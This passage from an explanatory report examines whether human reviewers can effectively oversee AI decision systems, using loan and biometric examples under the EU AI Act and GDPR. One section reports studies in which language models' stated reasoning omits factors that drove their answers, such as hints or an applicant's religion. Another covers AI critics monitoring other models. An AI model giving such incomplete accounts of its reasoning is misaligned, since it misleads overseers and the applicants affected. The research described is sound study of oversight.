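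The Norwegian trial was larger, but some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and the trial counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in the laboratory. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, is also reassuring. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has established it. The doctors in all these studies kept performing the whole examination themselves. A loan officer who only approves finished recommendations gets much less practice, so even the Norwegian result gives limited reassurance about his skills.

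### A company that doubled its output

Each of these experiments isolates one effect, but at a real company several can occur at once, and managers can also decide to have people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

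The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
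|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and they simply approved the additional work. After adjusting for size, pull requests written by AI were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments, so reviewers didn't neglect AI's work in particular.

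Yet the usual quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat". The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality because it measures what reviewers let through, and it would rise if they approved everything without reading it. A low override rate at the bank is just as ambiguous.

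Reversals are better evidence, since a company undoes a change only after somebody has noticed a problem. They stayed stable, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer did, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much. But flaws that nobody has noticed yet don't cause reversals, and neither does working code that has become hard to maintain. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such problems.

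A bank would have even less to go on, since a wrong refusal doesn't make anything crash.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the company wasn't unique. Across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only continuously active projects. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference.

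### Looking closely at a sample

At five minutes per case, the bank's ten reviewers can check 840 decisions a day, or about 4% of the total. One way to choose them is at random. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, the probability that one random case is correct is 1 − *e*, and the probability that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the bank needs to bring that probability down to 5%, which gives

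n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

With an error rate of 1%, the bank needs to review about 299 cases, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, they will find errors in 0.5% of cases on average, and the bank needs to review 598.

The required sample grows much larger if the errors are concentrated in a small group. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1% of recently self-employed applicants, who make up 2% of all cases, and makes no other mistakes. A random sample must then contain 14,950 cases to include, on average, 299 recently self-employed applicants.

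| Where the errors are | Cases to check | Reviewers needed for one day, at five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all decisions, and reviewers notice every error | 299 | 3.6 |
| 1% of all decisions, and reviewers notice half | 598 | 7.1 |
| 1% of decisions within a group that makes up 2% of cases | 14,950 | 178 |

The bank can avoid most of the work in the last row by drawing a separate sample of 299 from the group. But it must already suspect a problem in that group's decisions, and it needs data showing who belongs to the group. Banks often lack such data on ethnic origin or disability, or have no right to use it for this purpose.

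Even a sample that works as intended corrects very few errors. If 200 of the day's decisions are wrong, 299 random cases will contain about three of them, and the other 197 will go uncorrected. The sample is useful as a warning. When reviewers find a wrong refusal, somebody has to find out why the model made it and search for others with the same cause. Finding one error also doesn't show how common errors are. To estimate a rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point, the bank would need to review about 1,500 cases, which would take its reviewers nearly two days.

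### Sending people the doubtful cases

The bank could instead have its reviewers decide the cases the model is least certain about, as it already does with applicants between the two thresholds. The bank that Baer and Schnall studied worked this way. Its software decided 64,950 straightforward requests in a month and left about 30,000 to people.

Such routing sends reviewers the decisions most likely to be wrong. If 84 of the 840 least certain decisions are wrong, reviewers see an error in one file in ten instead of one in a hundred, which should also make them less likely to overlook one. But these cases can be hard for people too. In one of the experiments described earlier, people who rejected a wrong AI suggestion on low-confidence questions seldom found the right answer themselves.

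The larger weakness is that nobody opens the files containing the remaining 116 of the day's 200 errors. A model calculates its confidence from the same data as its decision. If the credit agency has attached a stranger's missed payments to an applicant's file, the data describe someone who rarely pays her debts, and the model refuses her with high confidence. Nothing in the data indicates a mix-up, so her file is not among the doubtful ones sent for review.

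If human reviewers see only low-confidence decisions, they miss the confident errors, even when the confidence estimates are accurate. Of the decisions that a well-calibrated model makes with 99% confidence, 99% are correct. If it makes 10,000 such decisions, about 100 are wrong and go unreviewed. A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about a small group, or become overconfident when the economy changes.

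It therefore makes sense to combine routing with sampling. The reviewers could take the 500 least certain cases and a random 340 from the rest. If the model is wrong in 1% of its confident decisions, the random sample gives them at least a 95% chance of encountering an error.

### Watching the totals

Charts of overall results take almost no time per case and cover every decision. They are also sensitive to widespread faults. If a bank normally refuses 20% of its 20,000 daily applicants, chance typically moves the number of refusals up or down by about 57 a day (the standard deviation, √(20,000 × 0.2 × 0.8)). A rise to 21% adds 200 refusals a day, far more than chance would usually produce.

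The same chart is nearly useless for spotting a problem in a small group. If the refusal rate among 400 self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 25%, total refusals rise by only 20, well within the normal variation. On a chart of that group alone, the increase would be two and a half times the usual variation, enough to prompt someone to open a few files. As with sampling, the bank has to know which groups to chart. Totals also can't show whether a refusal was wrong. A higher refusal rate may mean that the model is faulty or that more people with heavy debts applied.

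### What the two laws make of this

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to look at every loan decision, so a mixture of routing, samples and charts could satisfy it, depending on what happens after a reviewer finds a problem. If a sample shows that the model counts repaid loans as open debts, the reviewers need the power to stop the model and a way to find and reverse earlier refusals made for the same reason. The vendor should build a search for these refusals into the software, because ten people can't find all the affected applicants by hand.

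Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same arrangement leaves nearly all the decisions solely automated. Even if officers properly consider 840 applications before the bank replies, the article still covers the other 19,160. Reviewing a sample after the reply doesn't remove any decisions from its scope.

The bank therefore needs an exception for the decisions that nobody has reviewed. Applicants can then usually request a human review, and these reviews may take more time than the sampling. If the bank refuses 4,000 people a day and 5% of them request a review, 200 half-hour reviews would take 100 hours a day. The ten reviewers work a total of only 70 hours a day, so the bank would have to hire more people before it could sample any files.

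If the ten reviewers clicked through each case in 12.6 seconds, the decisions would probably still fall under Article 22, and the reviewers would have no time for the samples and charts that could satisfy Article 14. The bank would do better to admit that software makes most of its decisions, find a valid exception to Article 22, and use its reviewers for complaints, doubtful cases and samples.

The stadium has no such choice, because two people must confirm every match. At 30 seconds per alert, each of the two reviewers needs 55 minutes to check the evening's 110 alerts. But if 90 of them arrive in the half hour before kick-off, each reviewer has only 20 seconds per alert. The stadium can then employ more reviewers, let some alerts wait or raise the similarity threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but lets more banned visitors in unnoticed.

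## Why complex models are harder to check

Even with half an hour for each file, a loan officer can catch an error only if something he can see or test reveals it. How much he can see or test depends on the kind of system he is checking.

### One application, four systems

An applicant earns €3,000 a month, pays €900 in rent and has worked for her employer for two years. She has always paid her debts, but the credit agency has attached the missed payments of a woman with the same name to her record.

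Suppose the bank uses a points table that gives 30 points for an income above €2,500, 20 for rent below a third of income and 15 for two years with one employer, and subtracts 25 for missed payments. She gets 40 points and needs 50, so the bank refuses her. The officer can do this sum in his head and see that she would have passed without the missed payments. If he asks her about them, he will learn of the mix-up.

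Now suppose the bank uses a statistical model with 400 variables that interact. Missed payments might lower one applicant's score by 60 points and another's by five, depending on their savings, age and job. The officer can't calculate this himself, but if he suspects the missed payments mattered, he can have the software run the file again without them and see how far the score rises. Software can also estimate which inputs mattered most, though such estimates simplify what the model does.

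A language model would read the application, bank statements and credit record and write a page recommending refusal because of a weak repayment history. The officer could check each factual statement against the documents. But the page would contain no calculation leading to the recommendation, and if he ran the model again, he might get different wording or even a different recommendation.

An agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. It might look up an applicant's credit record, email her for a missing payslip, add up her debts, write the assessment and send the refusal. If it retrieves the wrong person's record, every later step can still be consistent with that record.

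| System | What the officer can recompute | What he must trust | What would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | The whole score | The input data and the choice of weights | A line that doesn't match the applicant's documents |
| Model with 400 variables | Nothing by hand, but he can rerun it with changed inputs | The training data, and how the model combines the variables | A score that changes oddly when one input changes |
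| Language model | Sums and facts quoted in the text | The selection of facts and the weight each received | A statement the documents contradict, or a different answer to an equivalent file |
| Agent | Single steps, if the system logged them | The choice of steps and sources, and everything he doesn't open | A log entry that doesn't match its source, or an action nobody expected |

The points table is the easiest to check, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. Its weights may be poor, and the officer can't tell that from one file. A bank might reasonably prefer a complex model that makes fewer errors to a simple one whose errors are easier to find, but it should count the difficulty of checking the complex model as a disadvantage.

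### Where the difficulty comes from

Several problems make these systems hard to check, and they need different remedies.

One reason complex models are harder to check is that nobody can read a large model's reasoning from its internal workings. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and an officer could not learn from a list of them why the model recommended a refusal. Publishing the model helps researchers run tests on it, but doesn't explain its recommendations.

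The bank may also wait years to learn the right answer, and it never learns it for applicants it refused. This problem affects the points table as much as the agent. A written assessment may have no single right answer, since two careful officers could weigh a short employment history differently.

The output may also depend on expertise that the reviewer lacks. A language model can summarise the accounts of an applicant's Polish company and apply Polish tax rules that the officer has never studied. This matters less if the answer is much easier to check than to produce. An officer who knows no tax law can confirm that a quoted figure appears on page 14, but not that page 14 was the right page to rely on.

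Fluent text can also hide missing evidence. If the bank is missing three months of payslips, a points table shows a blank. A language model may instead write that the applicant has a stable income, and that sentence reads the same whether it is based on twelve payslips or one.

Finally, a system can change after the officer has learned its weaknesses. If the vendor updates its model every three months and the bank needs two years to see which borrowers default, the model will have changed eight times before the bank can judge the first version. The bank can rerun a fixed set of old applications after each update to see which decisions changed. Officers could then review those files, but the comparison wouldn't show which version was right.

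### Fifty steps at 99% reliability

An agent's small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to process a loan file and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that a file has no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of files contain at least one error.

| Reliability of each step | Files with an error after 10 steps | Files with an error after 50 steps |
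|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |

To keep errors out of 99% of files, each of the 50 steps would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

In practice, steps aren't independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult files, fewer than 39% of files will contain one. In the extreme case, the agent gets every step wrong in 1% of files and none wrong in the rest. Many errors are also harmless, and an agent may correct some of its own. But a serious error can spoil later steps that the agent carries out correctly, such as adding up debts that belong to the wrong woman. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this spreading failure a cascade and gives the example of a poisoned document that leads to an action.

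At 30 seconds per step, the officer needs 25 minutes to check all 50 steps in a file. If he checks ten steps at random and corrects every error he finds, the share of files containing an error falls from 39% to 33%. He would do better to check the few steps that the rest depend on, such as whether the credit record belongs to the applicant.

An officer who reviews the finished file can withdraw a refusal, but he can't take back an email in which the agent told the applicant's employer about her loan application. The bank should therefore require approval before any step it can't undo. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish recommending, deciding and acting, and propose a record that links the source data to the decision, the action and its effects. This would at least let the officer trace a refusal back to the wrong credit file.

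### When explanations help and when they persuade

Having the system explain itself is an obvious remedy for opacity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that try to improve their understanding of the AI. Experiments support the first approach more than the second.

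In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half also got written explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they didn't help people reject wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

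Explanations still improved overall accuracy slightly, because they led participants to follow the AI more often and the AI was usually right. This does not show that participants became better at detecting errors, since a sentence with no information would have had the same effect if it had made them trust the AI more. Even participants who received everything the system could show them were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

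The experiment also tested whether it helps to show how the AI assessed the photographs and the technical specifications separately. When the two assessments agreed, people who could see this followed more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing this made almost no difference. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

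A loan officer might make the same mistake. If his screen shows that the model's "income assessment" and "repayment assessment" both favour refusal, he may think he has two reasons to refuse, when both assessments rely on the same misread document.

Explanations can also take attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Several participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the number of suggestions they accepted didn't change significantly.

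People also do not reliably tell good advice from bad when they reconsider an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations seemed most convincing to people with no experience of AI.

Explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI more when they made its answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with mazes. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the AI's answer without them, but on hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they have little reason to verify an explanation when that takes as long as doing the task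 themselves.

Results also differ between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that in one task, people who saw a language model's explanations recovered from the fewest wrong predictions and those who saw probabilities from the most, though the differences weren't statistically significant. In another comparison, explanations did best at helping people both follow correct predictions and recover from wrong ones.

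This suggests that a link to the bank statement the model relied on is more useful to the bank's officer than a paragraph explaining why the model rated the applicant as risky, because the officer can open the statement and check whose name is on it.

### When the stated reasons are incomplete

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output like any other text the model produces, and it can leave out something that determined the answer. The officer could therefore check it line by line, like the record of a calculation, and still miss that factor.

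*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for stated reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that it contains all the information from the input that affected the answer; and necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. If a model would have refused the applicant whatever it had written about her debts, that passage is a justification after the fact.

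In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning was complete. They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in the stated reasoning in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on loan decisions. Seven language models decided on two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications, with the versions differing in one detail. The study looked for details that changed decisions in one direction more often than the other, but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

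In one pair of applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its explanation for the refusal was that the debts were too high relative to income, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across all the applications, the model approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved applicants 4.8 points more often if the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often if its tone was formal.

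An officer who read only one of the two assessments would have found a sensible reason and no factual error. Only comparing them shows that something else affected the decision. Even then, separating a systematic effect from the ordinary variation in a model's answers requires many pairs.

These results are limited because the applications were artificial, the models date from 2025, and the method can find only factors that another language model proposed. Altering the sentences may also have changed more than the intended detail. Some of the factors could be legitimate, though religion seems unlikely to be. An omission may mean only that the text is incomplete, not that the model was built or trained to deceive anyone.

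A model's stated reasoning is more trustworthy in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research which found that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. In other cases it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. The officer can therefore probably trust the written steps by which a model adds up 14 debts more than its account of why the applicant seems unreliable. The bank should also be careful about copying such an account into the explanation it owes the applicant by law.

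### What a recruitment system leaves unanswered

The AI Act requires that reviewers can understand a high-risk system's limits, interpret its output and override it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) shows how hard it can be to demonstrate this when recruitment software contains a third party's language model. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's main technical requirements into 488 questions for the company that builds the system.

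In their example, the software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, calculates how well they match and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The builder can answer many of the questions on Article 14 however complex the model is, such as who does the overseeing, at which stage, and how to stop the system. Others are much harder:

- What helps the recruiter interpret a score? A language model can write an explanation, but the toolkit warns that such explanations may be unreliable and asks how the builder deals with that.
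- Which malfunctions will the system report to the recruiter? The model's developer may change it without the builder's control, and a small shift in how it reads foreign CVs wouldn't cause any error message.
- When should the recruiter disregard the output? The toolkit suggests that the system could give no score when it is uncertain, but this helps only if its uncertainty matches how often it is wrong.
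- What happens to applicants the system has already processed when somebody stops it? To find those it treated wrongly, the builder needs to know which version of the model scored them and may need access to that version.

The builder can run more tests on an open model, such as measuring how much each part of a CV contributed to a score. With a closed model, the builder depends largely on what the developer discloses. The AI Act requires the developer to give the builder general information about the model, but the more detailed documentation goes only to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves gaps in the evidence the builder needs, although the builder remains legally responsible for the finished system.

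The Act also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. A large bank may be able to negotiate good terms, but a small software firm probably has to accept the developer's standard ones. The EU's AI Office is supposed to develop voluntary model contract terms, but they were not yet available when the study appeared.

The toolkit shows what a builder would need to know, but nobody has measured whether it improves oversight. Even if a builder answered all 488 questions in good faith, recruiters could still miss most of the errors.

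### The dispute over effective oversight

Some researchers doubt that people can still oversee such systems effectively. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies assume an ability people haven't shown. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results. Wilson and colleagues take up this argument and cite a 2025 article by Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller on whether human oversight of AI is still possible at all. They want evidence that a human's presence has an effect, though they don't reject every combination of people and machines.

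Baum and Laux are more optimistic. Under their standard, an overseer must be prepared and in a position to reduce the risks substantially, but doesn't need to follow the model's reasoning.

Much of the disagreement depends on what oversight requires. If a reviewer must understand how the system reached each result, effective oversight of a large language model is impossible today, even with a written explanation. If the reviewer only has to check results and intervene, whether oversight is possible depends on the task. A reviewer can verify that an agent used the right credit record, but cannot verify on the day of the decision that an applicant would have defaulted two years later.

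The wording of Article 14 is closer to the second view. Reviewers must "properly understand" the system's capabilities and limitations, which is less demanding than understanding its internal workings. But they must also be able to interpret its output correctly, and it is doubtful that they can if the stated reasons omit the factors that drove the decision.

Defenders of complex models can reply that people are opaque too. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because of her accent and sincerely believe the reason was her short employment history. In one respect a model is easier to test, because the bank can give it the same file twice with one detail changed, whereas an officer would remember the first version. This is a good reason to test models, but testing doesn't help an officer assess the individual file in front of him, and a model with a hidden bias applies it to every application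 the bank receives.

The bank can also avoid part of the problem by choosing a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are in tables with meaningful variables. Most credit data are of this kind. A bank should find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a model its officers can follow before it asks them to oversee one they can't. A points table can't process a 40-page business plan, but a language model could extract the figures and leave the scoring to the table. The officer could then check the figures against the plan and recalculate the score.

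### AI tools that help the reviewer

If a system's output is too long or too specialised for a person to check alone, another AI system might help by finding relevant evidence or criticising the output.

The best evidence for the first kind of help comes from a task much like checking loan files. When somebody sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor without a hearing, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 such cases that the creditor had won and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court shouldn't have ruled for the creditor.

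In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and links every recommendation to passages in the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across requirements and about 26% faster. The gains were largest where students otherwise had to search through many pages. When students had to check the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued in time, the assistant raised accuracy from 78% to 88% and cut the time needed by about a third.

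Easier checking may explain the gains, but the trial doesn't prove it, because no group received recommendations without the linked passages. The improvement also came more from rejecting fewer valid claims than from finding more defects. The trial included too few defects to show much about the catch rate. For example, six cases had a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, and each group found half of them. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. They also had ten minutes per case, much longer than the court's staff.

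*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained to find faults in computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false criticism.

Other forms of help have done little or made things worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct. Those shown an AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the statements the AI had got wrong. Search results alone, or a debate about the statement, neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, one form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on difficult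 questions the AI had answered correctly. On those it had got wrong, where reviewers most need help, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

A critic may also share the errors of the system it checks. Suppose a language model assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A critic that works independently and catches 80% of errors would leave ten. But if the critic is built on the same model and misreads the same documents in 25 of the 50 cases, it will miss all 25 and catch only 20 of the rest, leaving 30. An officer who opens only the files that the critic flags will not see those 30 errors. A critic from a different developer might do better, though two models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

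The AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. It doesn't prohibit them from using software, and Article 14 itself refers to tools for interpreting a system's output. An officer who uses a software assistant to find the right payslip and then decides for himself is still overseeing the system. If a critic model closes 950 of 1,000 files without anyone opening them, people may still be overseeing the system as a whole, provided they also sample the closed files and can stop both models. But the GDPR would treat those 950 decisions as solely automated, since a second model adds no human involvement. For remote biometric identification, software can't replace either of the two people who have to confirm a match.

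If the assistant assesses how likely the applicant is to repay, as well as finding documents, it is probably a high-risk system itself, in which case the bank must also assign people who can oversee it.

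## Proving that oversight works, and who answers when it fails

A bank can give its loan officers training, time and the power to overrule the model, and still not know whether they catch its errors. A regulator inspecting the bank has the same difficulty. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can see that a company has assigned and trained somebody, but this is "a poor proxy" for that person's ability to correct a wrong output.

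The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance with its basic principles, and Uber lost a case in Amsterdam because it couldn't show what its two reviewers had contributed. A bank that wants better evidence has to measure what its officers do. In a May 2026 checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests tracking the error detection rate, or catch rate, and how often reviewers override the system. The checklist is for EU institutions and isn't a formal test of compliance, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to companies too. The catch rate is more informative than the override rate, because a low override rate is hard to interpret.

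### One hundred planted errors

Suppose the bank prepares 100 fictitious loan files in which the model's recommendation is wrong, and mixes them into its officers' ordinary work over three months. The officers reject 70 of the 100 recommendations, so the catch rate is 70%.

Another 100 files would probably have given a slightly different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson score interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of test files, the interval runs between

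[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 100, the true catch rate plausibly lies between 60% and 78%. If the officers had caught 14 of 20, the range would be 48% to 85%. With 280 of 400, it would be 65% to 74%.

The formula treats the files as independent. If ten officers each receive ten files and one of them approves everything without reading, the results cluster by officer and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The test also gives little information about individual officers. An officer who caught seven of the ten errors in his files could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the bank shouldn't use these numbers to decide who gets a bonus.

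The overall catch rate can be much higher than the rate for one group of applicants. Suppose 20 of the 100 files concern self-employed applicants, and officers catch the errors in only eight of those files but in 62 of the other 80. The catch rates are 40% and 78%, and their intervals (22% to 61% and 67% to 85%) don't overlap. Officers probably do miss more errors in self-employed applicants' files, perhaps because they can't interpret the accounts.

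The bank also needs files with correct recommendations, to measure the false override rate. If officers reject eight of 400 such files, that rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.0% to 3.9%. If the model errs in 5% of cases and officers catch 70% of those errors, they do more harm than good once the false override rate exceeds about 3.7%. The interval extends slightly above that, so the bank couldn't quite rule out net harm. With 20 rejections among 1,000 correct files, the interval would end at 3.1%, and the bank could be more confident that its officers do more good than harm.

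### Why planted errors may be too easy

The bank can only plant errors it has thought of. If nobody knows that the model misclassifies parental leave as unemployment, no test file will contain that mistake, and the bank won't learn whether its officers can spot it.

Planted errors can also look artificial. Suppose an employee takes a sound application and changes the model's "approve" to "refuse". Everything in the file still supports approval, so the refusal stands out. The model's own mistakes often come from something misleading in the file, which may also mislead the officer. The bank could reuse real errors from upheld complaints, though these are only the errors that somebody noticed.

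Officers who know about the test may read more carefully, and the planted files make errors more common, which by itself helps people find them. But an officer can't phone a fictitious applicant, so the test may underrate someone who catches errors by asking questions.

Airports have long used a version of this test. Their software inserts fake weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The EDPS checklist recommends similar "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided the exercise doesn't harm their work or anyone affected by the decisions. The bank must therefore ensure that no planted file results in a letter to a real person.

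### Comparing decisions before and after review

The bank can check how much the results from planted files overstate its officers' performance by re-examining real files. Two experienced colleagues decide 1,000 reviewed applications afresh, without seeing the model's recommendation or the officer's decision. Suppose that, judged against their decisions, the model was wrong in 40 cases, and that officers rejected 18 of those 40 recommendations and 12 of the 960 correct ones.

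The catch rate on real errors is then 45%, with an interval from 31% to 60%, well below the 70% on planted errors. Review reduced the bank's wrong decisions from 40 to 34, by correcting 18 and adding 12 new ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. The bank can make this comparison without sending out unreviewed refusals, because its software logged the model's recommendations.

At half an hour per file, the exercise takes two people 1,000 hours. They can also be wrong, and when they disagree about a file, it may have no clear right answer.

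Time per case is much easier to collect. A regulator should ask for the whole distribution, because an average of six minutes can hide a few files that took an hour and hundreds that took 30 seconds. Short times can reveal that reviews were hurried, but a file may also stay open while the officer takes a break, so a long time doesn't prove that the review was careful.

Written reasons for overrides are useful if they contain something another person can check, such as "the missed payments belong to a customer born in 1961". An auditor can't check a reason like "professional judgment". But if only overrides require a reason, agreeing with the model is easier than overriding it. The bank could avoid this by also asking for a reason in a random sample of cases where the officer agrees.

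### Twelve assumptions that fail

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a longer paper on why human oversight falls short. It sets out 12 mistaken assumptions and illustrates each with a case.

| Mistaken assumption | Case cited against it |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
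| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| It doesn't influence people's judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Durham police frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power over the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
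| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job-centre staff lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressants when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM's cancer treatment advice |
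| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading violence risk scores |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching a television show |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian officials under pressure to issue debt notices passed many without proper review |

The cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, since most of them became known because something had gone wrong. Some cases fit the assumptions only loosely; the exam example, for instance, is about an advisory group, not people who checked individual grades.

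The fourth assumption matters most for Article 22. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests treating the system as if it made the decisions itself. That would be a useful rule for the bank, although the EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law.

The paper recommends that employers give reviewers decent working conditions, enough time and the freedom to override the system without fear of punishment. Training should include real failures of the system, because direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. For high-stakes decisions, according to the paper, models that people can follow, such as decision trees, have clear advantages. If two people check a decision, they can do so one after the other, or in parallel without knowing each other's answer.

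The paper also recommends that outside auditors examine the reviewers as well as the software. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. A rate that high should be investigated further, and planted errors would help.

The later checklist turns some of this into controls that an auditor could verify. Among other things, an organisation should:

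- set a maximum workload for each shift;
- let reviewers halt the whole system without risk of reprisal;
- regularly have them decide cases without the system;
- audit a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, covering favourable and unfavourable outcomes;
- reassess the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm isn't ready for use. A bank whose officers catch hundreds of errors a week should therefore fix the model before counting those catches as a success of oversight.

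Neither document includes a pass mark for oversight. The 2025 paper calls for standard metrics of oversight performance. Until they exist, one bank can report its catch rate on obvious errors and another on subtle ones, with no way to compare the two.

### Green's demand for evidence first

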